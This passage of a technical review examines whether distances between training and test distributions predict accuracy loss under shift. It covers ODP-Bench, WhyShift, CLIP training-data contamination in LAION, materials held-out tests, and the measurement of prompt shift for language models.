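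For each of 12 networks, the team measured the accuracy lost under 11 of the corruptions in ImageNet-C and fitted a straight line relating each measure of distance to the loss. They used the line to predict accuracy on eight other corruptions, mostly blurs, and on six natural test sets: three versions of ImageNetV2, a set of video frames, a set of sketches and the renditions in ImageNet-R. They also fitted the line on natural shifts and used it to predict losses under corruption. The table gives the average prediction error in percentage points.

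| Predictor | Fitted on corruptions, tested on other corruptions | Fitted on corruptions, tested on natural shifts | Fitted on natural shifts, tested on corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no loss | 32.8 | 23.4 | 32.0 |
| Discriminator, 2(1 − 2e) | 5.2 | 33.5 | 16.3 |
| Discriminator, AUC | 4.2 | 20.7 | 14.5 |
| Rotation task | 9.4 | 11.5 | 5.9 |
| Fréchet distance | 3.8 | 11.3 | 5.6 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 4.9 | 10.4 | 8.3 |
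| Average confidence (no fitting) | 7.5 | about 9 | 9.2 |
| Difference of confidences | 3.9 | 5.0 | 7.0 |

The distances predicted the loss of accuracy well from one set of corruptions to another. Fréchet distance did as well as any other measure there, but its error tripled on natural shifts. One of the discriminator scores was worse than assuming that the network would lose no accuracy. The difference of confidences had an error of 5 points, about 46% less than the error of average confidence alone. Replacing the straight line with a small neural network led to the same conclusions, so the shape of the fitted curve did not cause the larger errors.

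The distances do contain some information. Even on natural shifts, Fréchet distance and maximum mean discrepancy gave less than half the error of the naive assumption. When Guillory and colleagues fitted the line on natural shifts and used it to predict losses under corruption, Fréchet distance predicted them better than the difference of confidences did. Across the natural shifts, the discriminators' scores correlated with lost accuracy better than Fréchet distance did, but they gave the worst predictions. Larger scores tended to go with larger losses, but the number of points lost per unit of distance differed between natural shifts and corruptions, so the line fitted on corruptions was wrong for natural shifts.

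Pooling results across networks can also hide the relationship between distance and lost accuracy. Fréchet distance and maximum mean discrepancy looked uninformative when all 12 networks were pooled, but their correlation with lost accuracy was much higher for a single ResNet-18. These distances are measured in each network's own features, so their scales differ between networks.

Every method failed on ImageNet-A, where the networks lost about 87 points. With lines fitted on corruptions, the predictions from Fréchet distance were off by 71 points and those from the difference of confidences by 39. People had selected these images for their effect on a classifier, but that effect was not visible in either the features or the confidences.

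The difference of confidences is computed from the model's outputs, so it isn't a distance between P and Q. It can differ between two networks for the same pair of distributions, and it is negative for a network that becomes more confident on shifted data. Its success is evidence that accuracy can be predicted without labels, but it can't be used in a definition of robustness that requires a distance independent of the model.

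### ODP-Bench and the ranking of models

Most later methods also used the model's outputs. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten of them on 29 shifted test sets with 1,444 trained models. The sets cover corruptions, drawings and other styles, new camera locations, later years, different hospitals and demographic groups. Of these sets, 27 contain images and two contain text.

The benchmark measures something slightly different from Guillory and colleagues' experiment. For each test set, it ranks the models by predicted performance and by actual accuracy, and reports the correlation between the two rankings. A distance that depends only on the data would give every model the same value, so it could not rank them. The benchmark therefore tests whether a method can choose the best model for a given shift, but not whether it can tell a harmful shift from a harmless one.

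Four methods performed best. Average thresholded confidence sets a confidence threshold so that the share of held-out examples above it equals the model's accuracy on them, then uses the share of new examples above that threshold as the predicted accuracy. The agreement method uses how often different models give the same answer. Neighbourhood invariance checks whether a model's answer stays the same after small changes to the image. COTT computes the cost of matching the model's predictions on the new data to the true labels of held-out data, and applies a threshold to the costs. Thresholded confidence reached a correlation above 0.7 on 19 of the 29 sets, agreement on 20 and COTT on 18. Neighbourhood invariance did so on 15 of the 27 image sets.

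| Test set | What changes | Thresholded confidence | Agreement | COTT | Difference of confidences | Methods above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 9 of 10 |
| NICO++ | backgrounds | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.74 | 9 of 10 |
| ImageNetV2 | repeated collection | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 5 of 10 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | years and regions | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.17 | 4 of 10 |
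| iWildCam (wildlife) | camera locations | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.34 | none |
| Camelyon17 (tissue) | hospitals | 0.30 | −0.64 | 0.67 | −0.51 | 2 of 10 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | worst demographic group | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.85 | −0.75 | 1 of 10 |

The difference of confidences passed on only five sets. *ODP-Bench* describes the method as ranking models by the change in confidence alone. Guillory and colleagues start from held-out accuracy, and leaving it out may explain part of the poor result. The version of COTT without the threshold, which is a Wasserstein distance between predicted and true labels, passed on seven sets.

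On the three sets built from the worst-performing subgroup, most methods failed and many ranked the models backwards. In one of these sets, the task is to recognise blond hair, and nearly all the blond people in the training data are women. Networks learn to rely on this and classify blond men as not blond, with high confidence. To check whether small groups alone caused the failures, the team split another collection by object class, with no such misleading feature. The methods worked about as well on single classes as on the whole collection.

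The size of the shift explains only some of the failures. Neighbourhood invariance became less reliable as the corruptions in ImageNet-C grew more severe. But many methods did well on NICO++ and ObjectNet, which also differ strongly from their training data. The team suggests that NICO++ is easy because the relation between images and labels hardly changes, even though the backgrounds change a great deal.

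### The kind of shift and its size

That explanation can be tested on tabular data, where each case is a row of recorded facts such as age, occupation and education. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, built a benchmark called WhyShift from US census records and traffic data. For each pair of places or periods, they divide the loss of accuracy into a part due to a change in the inputs and a part due to a change in how inputs relate to labels (concept shift).

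The method, which they take from earlier work, compares P and Q on inputs that are common in both. Suppose a model has 10% error on P and 21% on Q. On the shared inputs, its error is 12% when labels follow P's rule and 20% when they follow Q's. Only the labels differ between those two figures, so 8 of the 11 points lost come from the changed relation between inputs and labels. The other 3 come from the change in inputs.

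| Task and shift | Accuracy lost | Share due to the changed relation | R² between accuracies on P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi journeys, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health cover, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Road accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
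| Public health cover, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, mostly young to mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The two income shifts reduce accuracy by about the same amount, but for opposite reasons. A distance computed on inputs alone could in principle detect the whole change from younger to older workers. In Puerto Rico, the same job and education go with a different income, and such a distance could not detect this change, which accounts for roughly nine points of lost accuracy. In 87% of 169 pairs with a loss of more than 8 points, a changed relation between inputs and labels accounted for more than half of the loss. The last column also shows that held-out accuracy, the basis of effective robustness, predicts shifted accuracy much less well when this relation changes.

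The mix of causes depends on the data. Liu and colleagues chose their settings to cover a wide range of concept shifts. Among their natural shifts, only those over time consisted mainly of new inputs, so they created the shift in age artificially. They also expect concept shift to be rarer in images and text, where the input usually contains the information needed to determine the label. A census record, by contrast, leaves out local wages and prices. On five older tabular benchmarks that compare groups by sex and race, the relation between input and label was largely the same in both groups.

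*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), in a version revised in August 2025, extends the study to eight data sets and 172 pairs of distributions. Changes in the relation between inputs and labels are still the most common kind of shift. Methods trained for the worst case in a ball around the training distribution did no better than ordinary methods, and their performance depended more on the type of model and its settings than on the ball's shape or radius.

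*When to Trust a PFN* (autumn 2026) addresses the same problem in monitoring, where a company wants an alarm when its model starts to fail. It studies networks pretrained to make predictions from a whole table at once. In its experiments on income and hospital readmission, the data shifted without harming accuracy. An alarm based on a distance such as total variation would still go off, as it would for the summer mix of day and night images, because the distance does not indicate whether a shift helps or hurts accuracy. The paper therefore estimates the lost accuracy separately and uses the distance only to confirm that a shift has occurred.

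Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, point out that the same change in the data can have different causes, which can affect the model quite differently. If the average recorded age of a firm's customers falls, younger people may have joined, or a software fault may be replacing missing ages with zero. Their method reproduces the change on older labelled data, separately for each cause. In experiments with simulated faults, this generally improved the estimates of current performance.

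### Evidence that a distance can work across tasks

One recent result suggests the opposite. In *TabMF*, Kamel, Atienza and colleagues (2026) trained networks to turn an entire labelled data set into a list of numbers, so that two samples of the same data set get lists that are close together. They tested this on TableShift, which *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* introduced in 2023. TableShift has 15 tasks from areas such as finance, education and healthcare, each with its own shift. For nine of these tasks, they measured the distance between the list for the ordinary test data and the list for the shifted test data.

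Ranking the nine tasks by distance gave nearly the same order as ranking them by the average accuracy that a range of models had lost on them. The rank correlation was 0.933, which would also result from swapping four separate pairs of neighbours in a perfect ranking. The tasks have different subjects and different causes of shift, so the relationship holds across several kinds of shift, not just across degrees of one kind.

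The networks receive the labels as well as the inputs, so the distance can reflect a change in the relation between them. This fits with what Liu and colleagues found, but it limits the practical use of the result, because anyone who has labels for the shifted data can measure the model's accuracy directly. The correlation also depended a good deal on the choice of representation, ranging from −0.15 to 0.933 across the seven that Kamel and colleagues compared. They decline to rank the methods on the basis of nine tasks. The test compares only rank order, so it is still unknown whether a given distance corresponds to the same number of lost points in each task.

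### A diagnostic based on weights and activations

If distances between data sets leave out the model, one might look inside the model for signs of robustness. Khaitan and Banerjee (2026), in *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, do this for fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives a signal from every neuron in the layer before. The contribution of neuron j to neuron i is its activation times the weight of the connection, N_ij = w_ij a_j. A connection counts as significant for an image if

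$$|N_{ij}|>n\sum_{k}N_{ik},$$

where n is the number of inputs to the layer. With contributions of 3, −1 and −1.5, the sum is 0.5 and the threshold is 1.5, so only the connection that contributes 3 is significant.

For each class of images, Khaitan and Banerjee record how often each connection is significant. They then compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence between these frequencies for every pair of classes. They hypothesize that a robust network sends different classes along clearly different paths, which gives a high average divergence, or separation.

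| Network and training | Original test images | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3, untrained | 0.008 | 0.026 (ImageNet-R) |
| InceptionV3, random labels | 0.012 | 0.006 (ImageNet-R) |
| InceptionV3, correct labels | 0.365 | 0.064 (ImageNet-R) |
| ResNet-50, correct labels | 0.227 | 0.078 (ImageNet-R) |
| ViT-B/32, correct labels | 0.121 | 0.034 (ImageNet-R) |
| Small AlexNet, correct labels | 0.282 | 0.193 (CIFAR-10.1), 0.116 (TinyImageNet) |

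 The InceptionV3, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 networks classify ImageNet pictures, and the small AlexNet classifies CIFAR-10.

Separation clearly distinguishes networks that have learned something general from one that has memorised random labels, whose separation is close to that of an untrained network. Three alternative measures, including a distance between activations, did not consistently make this distinction. Separation falls under distribution shift, and for CIFAR-10 it falls less on CIFAR-10.1, a close reproduction of the original test set, than on TinyImageNet.

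Khaitan and Banerjee do not compare separation with lost accuracy, so they do not show whether it measures robustness. InceptionV3's separation falls by 83% and ResNet-50's by 66%, but InceptionV3 may not lose more accuracy. The separation of the untrained InceptionV3 tripled on ImageNet-R, so separation can change a lot for reasons unrelated to what the network has learned. The definition of significance is also odd. If the contributions to a neuron have a negative sum, they all count as significant, however small, because an absolute value always exceeds a negative number. The method also needs the labels of the shifted images to sort them into classes, and it does not yet cover convolutional or attention layers.

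### One kind of shift at a time

These results can be reconciled with the nearly straight lines in *Control+Shift*, where accuracy fell steadily with nearest-neighbour distance, if each kind of shift has its own slope. Suppose dimming an image lowers a network's accuracy by 2 points per unit of distance and blurring lowers it by 10. At distances of 1, 2 and 3, the losses are 2, 4 and 6 points for dimming and 10, 20 and 30 for blurring. Distance predicts the loss perfectly within each kind of shift, but the correlation over all six cases is only 0.49. A line fitted to the blurring results predicts a loss of 30 points for dimming at distance 3, where the actual loss is 6. Guillory and colleagues' discriminators failed in a similar way.

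A distance can predict the loss of performance under one kind of shift but not another. *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning* (2025) tests a neural network that controls traffic lights at a junction. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, here of how traffic divides among the signal phases. With the number of vehicles fixed, the junction handled a smaller share of the traffic as this distance grew. When the number of vehicles varied and the division among phases stayed fixed, performance was best at about 4,000 vehicles, close to the training conditions, and fell with more or fewer. The distance between phase distributions does not measure this change in the number of vehicles.

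Even when a shift is along a single factor, its direction can matter as much as its distance. *Validity in machine learning for extreme event attribution* (2025) examines models that help to estimate how climate change affects extreme events. By a discriminator-based measure, the pre-industrial climate was 0.405 from present conditions, and a very warm climate at the end of this century was 1.378 away. The models' calibration error was 0.0013 in the nearer climate and 0.0063 in the farther one. But the nearer climate is cooler than today's and the farther one is hotter, and the models also did worse at high temperatures in historical data. With only two scenarios, one cannot tell whether the error rose because of distance or heat.

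The evidence so far suggests that, within one kind of shift, a larger distance often means a larger loss of performance, provided that the shift is varied in only one direction. Using the relation between distance and loss from one kind of shift to predict the loss under another has mostly failed in vision. A distance computed only on inputs must fail when the relation between inputs and labels changes. The results on the nine tasks in *TabMF* are the main reason to think that a better distance could predict losses more broadly.

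### An experiment that would decide the question

To settle the question, researchers would have to vary the kind of shift and its size separately. They would choose the distance measure and the features in advance, along with perhaps 20 kinds of shift, including natural ones, each at several strengths. For every network, they would fit the relation between distance and lost accuracy on all kinds but one, then predict the losses for the kind left out. Repeating this for each kind would show how well the distance measure works on new kinds of shift. Its predictions would have to be more accurate than those made by assuming that every shift lowers accuracy by the average amount, and than those made from the difference of confidences, which needs no distance.

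*CaliPPer* (2026), which concerns models that predict binding, has a suitable way of reporting the results. It sorts test cases by distance into four to eight equal groups, measures performance in each, and reports both the correlation between distance and performance and the slope, which is the change in performance per unit of distance. Two models can have similar correlations but very different slopes. If the same method were used to compare kinds of shift, similar slopes would mean that a distance of 0.3 lowers performance by roughly the same amount whatever kind of shift caused it. Strong correlations with slopes that differ several times over would mean that distances can be compared only within each kind of shift.

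The design also needs cases in which the inputs change by the same amount but their relation to the labels changes in only some of them. WhyShift's decomposition can identify these cases. More images would not make up for having few kinds of shift, since a thousand more blurred photographs still represent only one kind. Much of the material already exists. *ODP-Bench* offers 29 labelled test sets with trained models, and the revised WhyShift has 172 pairs of distributions. The remaining work is to compute the same few distances on all of them and compare those distances with the measured losses of performance.

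## Whether test sets called out-of-distribution are far from the training data

ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings of the objects in ImageNet. Researchers call it out-of-distribution because ImageNet consists almost entirely of photographs. They still call it that when they test models trained on images from the web, which include millions of drawings. A web-trained model may score well on the sketches because it is robust to unfamiliar styles or because it saw many drawings in training.

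The dispute has centred on CLIP, which has unusually high effective robustness on test sets called out-of-distribution. Researchers can search LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, and train their own CLIP models on chosen parts of it.

### Pruning the images closest to the test set

*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) measured how close each test image is to the training data. A trained CLIP network turned each image into a list of numbers, and the cosine of the angle between two lists gave the similarity of the images. A test image's score is its similarity to the closest training image, so a higher score means a smaller nearest-neighbour distance.

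In ImageNet-Sketch, 3.1% of the images have near duplicates in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% that have them in ImageNet's training set. ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, the collection of renditions, are closer to LAION-400M than to ImageNet's training set. ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A are about equally close to both training sets.

CLIP was more accurate on sketches that resembled images in LAION. It correctly classified 35% of the sketches with no similar counterpart there (similarity 0.38) and up to 69% of those with a duplicate. This alone does not show that the similar images caused the higher accuracy, since common objects may be easier to recognise and also have more lookalikes on the web. To test this, the team removed the training images most similar to the test set and retrained CLIP. Accuracy fell much more than when they removed the same number of images at random.

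The main experiment started from a deduplicated version of LAION with about 200 million images. For each sketch, the team deleted every LAION image that was more similar to it than the closest ImageNet training image was. This removed 8.3 million images, about 4% of the total. The team also added ImageNet's training images, so that each sketch had the same nearest-neighbour similarity to the pruned set as to ImageNet.

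Removing training images very similar to the test images lowered CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 50.2% to 44.8%. A model trained on ImageNet with the same held-out accuracy would score about 14%, so CLIP kept roughly 31 points of its 36-point advantage. The same procedure lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R from 72.9% to 69.5%. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that highly similar images help but do not explain most of CLIP's performance, which they attribute to the scale and diversity of its data. They note that the experiment is limited because, for a test sketch of a dog, it removed very similar sketches of dogs but left sketches of other animals and objects in the training set.

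### Removing every drawing

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes sample contamination, in which the training data contain copies or near copies of test images, from domain contamination, in which they contain other images of the same kind. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) draws a similar distinction for language models.

Audits that look for copied test items cannot detect domain contamination. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) checked 12 pairs of model and benchmark for signs that the model had seen the test items. It flagged two pairs, then attributed one flag to the order in which the benchmark lists its cases. The models in the other ten pairs may still have trained on many similar scans.

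Mayilvahanan and colleagues had to define a domain before they could remove it, so they labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand according to texture. Images with fine, realistic texture counted as natural, and sketches, paintings and graphics with flat or simplified texture counted as renditions. A third label covered mixed and unclear cases. They then trained classifiers to sort the rest of LAION, with thresholds strict enough that 98% of the validation images assigned to a class belonged to it. About 64% of LAION remained unsorted, so the shares of renditions below are minimums.

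| Training images | Closest training image to each sketch | Renditions | Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNet's level | at least 0.4% | about 14% |
| LAION and ImageNet, pruned for six test sets | same level | at least 6.4% | 44.1% |
| LAION and ImageNet, not pruned | closer | at least 7.9% | 50.2% |

The first two training sets are equally far from the sketches by nearest-neighbour similarity. But the pruned set still contains more than 11 million renditions, while the classifiers detected only about 5,000 in ImageNet.

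The team then trained CLIP models on sets of 57 million images and tested them on the usual test sets, after removing images of the wrong kind.

| Training set | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

When CLIP was trained only on natural images, without renditions such as drawings, its accuracy on most rendition test sets was about 0.4 times that of a model trained on the same number of random LAION images. This ratio hardly changed between 4 million and 57 million training images. But on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, the model trained only on natural images had as much effective robustness as the others, so CLIP's advantage on unfamiliar photographs does not come from having seen drawings.

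Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that CLIP's apparent robustness on sets such as ImageNet-Sketch is often an artefact of domain contamination, and say that this directly challenges the 2023 paper. The two papers' measurements are compatible, though. CLIP can recognise a sketch of a dog without a near copy in its training data, but does much worse when that data contains hardly any drawings. The disagreement is over whether the 31 points that remained after the pruning show generalisation to a distant distribution, and the second experiment makes that unlikely.

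The second experiment does not fully separate the effect of style from that of closeness, because deleting all renditions also deletes the nearest neighbours of most sketches. But the first experiment removed close neighbours until the training data was only as similar to the sketches as ImageNet is, and accuracy fell by only about five points. Most of the loss in the second experiment is therefore more likely due to removing the millions of less similar drawings. Photographs also help to some extent, since models trained on more of them needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on drawings.

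Whether a test set is far from the training data also depends on how broadly one defines the domain. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models on different mixtures of image styles, with a comparable number of images in each mixture, and tested them on sketches.

| Training data | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
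| Almost only natural images | 19.5% |
| Plus clip art, paintings, infographics and quick doodles | 30.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of other classes that are possible answers | 28.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of objects that are not possible answers | 36.9% |
| The same, plus sketches of the tested classes | 44.3% |

Training on other kinds of drawing provided over 40% of the gain from the full mixture. The model in the second row has generalised to an unseen domain if the domain is defined as "sketches", but not if it is defined as "renditions", which were in its training data.

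The training data are closer to the test set in the third row than in the second, but accuracy is slightly lower. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the model learns to assign every sketch to one of the classes it has seen as sketches. This shortcut doesn't reduce accuracy when those classes are excluded from the possible answers, as in the fourth row.

### Leaving out elements and crystal structures

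Materials scientists often test a model on a kind of material left out of its training data. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, ran more than 700 such tests on three databases. The models mainly predicted formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements. Each test left out all materials that contain a given element, contain an element from a given row or column of the periodic table, or have a given type of crystal symmetry.

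Most of the tests were easy. On the Materials Project database, ALIGNN, a neural network that represents a crystal as a graph of atoms and bonds, reached an R² above 0.95 for 85% of the left-out elements. XGBoost, a much simpler method based on decision trees, did so for 68%. When the test left out a space group, the finest classification of crystal symmetry, ALIGNN exceeded 0.95 every time. A slight distortion can move a crystal into a different symmetry class, so a training set without cubic crystals still contains structures almost identical to them.

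To check whether the test materials were really unlike the training materials, Li and colleagues took the features a model uses to represent each material and compressed them to two dimensions with UMAP. They then estimated the density of training materials around each test material, and counted the test material as covered by the training data if the density was above a chosen threshold.

| Left out of training | Test materials covered by the training data |
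|---|---|
| Any element in the fifth row of the periodic table | 93% |
| Materials with five or more elements | 92% |
| Magnesium | 76% |
| Oxygen | 13% |
| Hydrogen | 13% |

For oxygen, the R² was above 0.9 on the covered materials and close to 0 on the others.

*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023) cites discoveries of materials with five or more elements as an example of "emergent out-of-distribution capabilities". Li and colleagues reply that most such materials lie in regions that the training data covers well, and that prediction error was lower on them than on ordinary held-out materials. Accuracy also improved gradually with more data, without the sudden jump that "emergent" implies.

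More training data steadily lowered the error on the well-covered tests but could raise it on the distant ones. When the training data excluded fluorine, increasing it from 100 to 100,000 materials made predictions for fluorine compounds worse. When training data from a larger database excluded hydrogen, increasing it from 10,000 to a million materials raised the average error on hydrogen compounds fivefold, even though the held-out error kept falling. Longer training had a similar effect, as XGBoost's error on fluorine compounds fell for about 20 rounds and then rose while the held-out error was still falling.

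Some predictions with a low R² were still useful. ALIGNN's errors on hydrogen and oxygen compounds were largely systematic overestimates, and its predictions still had correlations of 0.7 and 0.9 with the true energies. The 2025 journal version by Li and colleagues reports good performance on "many" tests, where the earlier abstract had "most", but still concludes that most such tests measure interpolation.

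How far a missing element is from the training data depends on how the model represents elements. ALIGNN and the tree methods describe atoms by properties such as electronegativity and position in the periodic table, so a missing element can lie between familiar ones. LLM-Prop, a language model that reads text descriptions of crystals, treats each element as a separate symbol. It was accurate on held-out data but did worst on most of the tests with a missing element.

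A test on newer entries from the same database can be hard, even though it sounds milder than a test on an element missing from the training data. *A critical examination of robustness and generalizability of machine learning prediction* found that models trained on the 2018 version of the Materials Project could do far worse on compounds added by 2021. The new compounds may lie in regions that the old ones barely cover.

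Later work has tried to make the splits stricter. *Benchmarking GNNs for OOD Materials Property Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) warns that splits based on a material's overall composition or structure may leave hidden similarities between training and test data, so it groups materials by the arrangement of atoms around each atom. *Transfer Learning from Homogeneous to Heterogeneous* (2026) tested models on molybdenum alloys with an added element. Both of its test designs hold out an element, but only one keeps the added element out of the fine-tuning data entirely. The average energy error was 77 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom in that design and 20 in the other, where the fine-tuning data included some exposure to the element.

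### Three distances and their verdicts

An evaluator can measure the distance from a test set to the whole training distribution, measure the distance from each test example to its nearest training example, or check whether the training data include the test set's labelled domain. These three methods can disagree even in a simple case, such as a pedestrian detector trained on 990,000 day images and 10,000 night images.

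| Test set | Total variation from the training distribution | Nearest training image | Labelled domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night images only | 0.99 | may be very close | seen in training |
| The training mix, with 1% replaced by thermal images | 0.01 | close for 99%, far for 1% | unseen for 1% |

The detector has trained on 10,000 images of the kind in the first test set, even though that set is almost as far from the training distribution as possible. The only images it has never encountered are in the second test set, which is very close to the training distribution.

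In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out that the blur, noise and compression of ImageNet-C are common on the web, and they easily found examples in LAION. They therefore designed six distortions that should be rare there, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with stickers. The Fréchet distance between CLIP features was about 70 from LAION to LAION-C and about 40 from LAION to ImageNet-C. These distances are less direct evidence than the search for examples, because a narrow collection can be far from LAION as a whole even if LAION contains thousands of images like it.

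Li and colleagues also use difficulty as a proxy for distance, pointing out that models do worse on their benchmark than on ImageNet-C. By that measure, it is hard for any test set to demonstrate robustness, because a high score suggests that the test set was close to the training data. Some of the benchmark's difficulty is also deliberate, since they tuned the strongest distortions until either people or a standard network could only guess. One CLIP model scored 88% on pictures with a checkerboard of light and dark squares and 25% on pictures with stickers, although both distortions were meant to be new to it.

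The best models roughly matched the best of 19 human participants on three of the distortions and far exceeded them on the other three. If the distortions are absent from the training data, this result is better evidence of robustness than a high score on ImageNet-C.

In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) found that nearest-neighbour similarity, here a test image's similarity to its closest match in LAION-400M, predicted accuracy only weakly after CLIP was fine-tuned, or trained further on a specific task. Alignment, the similarity that CLIP assigned before fine-tuning to the image and the text of its correct label, predicted accuracy much better. They used alignment to split five test collections into "in-pretraining" and "out-of-pretraining" images. The best single method scored 84.7% on the first group and 57.1%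 on the second.

Despite these names, alignment measures how well CLIP has already connected an image with its label, not how far the image is from the training data. Alignment can be low because the object is small in the picture. Even a model trained on the target domain fell from 91.0% to 75.8% between the two groups, so the gap is partly because the second group is harder.

In drug design, evaluators must also choose which part of the input to compare. Co-folding models predict how a small molecule, the ligand, sits in a protein. *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (2026) describes a benchmark of 2,600 protein–ligand structures that are newer than the models' training data. Its makers compared each ligand's position and shape with those in the training set and found that the models largely memorise these positions and shapes. Judged by date alone, every case would have seemed new. *Structural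 Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026) notes that evaluators usually compare protein sequences and ligands' chemical fingerprints, which leaves out how the protein and ligand bind.

*MIRAGE* (2026) found that the accuracy of binding-strength predictions depended on how familiar the protein's family was, not on how chemically similar the ligand was to those in the training data. An evaluator who sorted the test cases by ligand similarity would have found no sign of memorisation.

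Removing similar cases had a larger effect in binding affinity prediction than in the first CLIP experiment. *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction* (2025) removed structures from a standard training set if they overlapped with the benchmark. After retraining, leading models scored substantially lower on the benchmark, although the paper's own model kept a high score. The CLIP result therefore may not hold in other fields.

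### What counts as extrapolation

Many of these papers describe the question as whether a model interpolates between its training examples or extrapolates beyond them. The answer depends on the definition of interpolation, and *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) contrasts two. Under the first, a prediction is interpolation only if the input lies in the convex hull of the training data, the set of all weighted averages of training examples. By this definition, almost every prediction about high-dimensional data is extrapolation.

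Even ordinary held-out images can count as extrapolation if the term means falling outside the convex hull of the training data. If 1,000 training examples and one new example are drawn from the same distribution, each with 3,072 independent values (as many as in a CIFAR-10 image), the chance that the new example lies between the lowest and highest training values is 99.8% for any one value, but only about 0.2% for all of them at once. An example outside that range in even one value is outside the convex hull. Real pixels are not independent, so the exact figure does not apply to images.

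The second definition assumes that realistic inputs lie on a much simpler surface within the space of all possible inputs. A prediction counts as interpolation if its input lies between training examples along that surface, so many inputs outside the convex hull count as interpolation. Applying this definition requires a description of the surface, which usually comes from a trained network.

*Can machines learn density functionals?* (2025), a review of machine learning in quantum chemistry, observes that researchers judge whether a task was interpolation only after seeing whether the model succeeds. If success makes a task interpolation, no model can ever be found to extrapolate. The density check on materials partly avoids this circularity because it does not use the prediction errors. But for neural networks it relies on learned features, and if those features do not capture what is new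 about a material, the check may place it among familiar ones. For the fifth row of the periodic table, Li and colleagues used fixed chemical and structural descriptors instead, and still found 93% of the test materials in covered regions.

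## Whether the definition can be applied to language models

Researchers could search CLIP's training data for drawings because LAION is public. Companies that make the leading language models rarely disclose the training text, which runs to trillions of words. Outsiders therefore cannot measure how far a question is from that text or check whether the text already contains the answer.

Even a developer with full access would have to decide what counts as P. Language models first learn to predict the next word of web pages and books, then train on example conversations, and often go through reinforcement learning, in which they write their own answers and receive a score for each. A question about tax law may be common on the web but absent from the example conversations. In reinforcement learning, the training text changes as the model does, so there is no fixed distribution to measure from.

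There is also no agreed way to measure the distance between distributions of text. Almost every long text is unique, so two samples from the same source have hardly any texts in common, and the total variation estimated from how often each text appears in them is close to 1. Wasserstein distance requires a distance between individual texts. If this is the number of character edits needed to turn one text into the other, "the drug is safe" is two edits from "the drug is unsafe" but far from "patients tolerate this medicine well". Kullback–Leibler divergence requires the probability of each text, which in practice has to be estimated with another language model.

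Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) therefore say in *At the Edge of Understanding* that it is challenging to define a truly out-of-distribution data set for such models. Researchers partly avoid the problem by training or fine-tuning models on text they chose themselves, so they know at least one training distribution P.

### Prompts from other times, users and places

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) takes P to be the prompts used for fine-tuning and Q the prompts that users send afterwards. Its framework, LENS, draws both from WildChat, a collection of a million messages that people sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024 in return for free access. About 479,000 of the conversations are in English, and each has a date, a scrambled IP address and a rough location.

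Seegmiller and Preum divided the prompts by time into 12 successive periods of equal size, by user into eight groups based on how early people joined and how much they wrote, and by location into nine regions, from California to Tokyo. They paired training prompts with test prompts from a later period, another group or another region, which gave 192 shifts. They fine-tuned three open models on each of the 27 training sets used in these shifts, producing 81 models.

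Their main measure of shift is MAUVE, which other researchers designed for comparing machine-written text with human text. A language model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, and an algorithm sorts the lists into clusters. P and Q then become the shares of prompts in each cluster. MAUVE compares both with mixtures of the two, R_λ = λP + (1 − λ)Q, and equals the area under the curve through the points

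$$\big(e^{-c\,KL(Q\|R_\lambda)},\;e^{-c\,KL(P\|R_\lambda)}\big),\qquad 0<\lambda<1.$$

Each mixture contains everything that P and Q contain, so the divergences stay finite even when P and Q share no cluster. MAUVE measures similarity, so it falls as the distance grows, from 1 for identical distributions to about 0.004 for distributions that share no cluster (with the usual scaling constant, c = 5).

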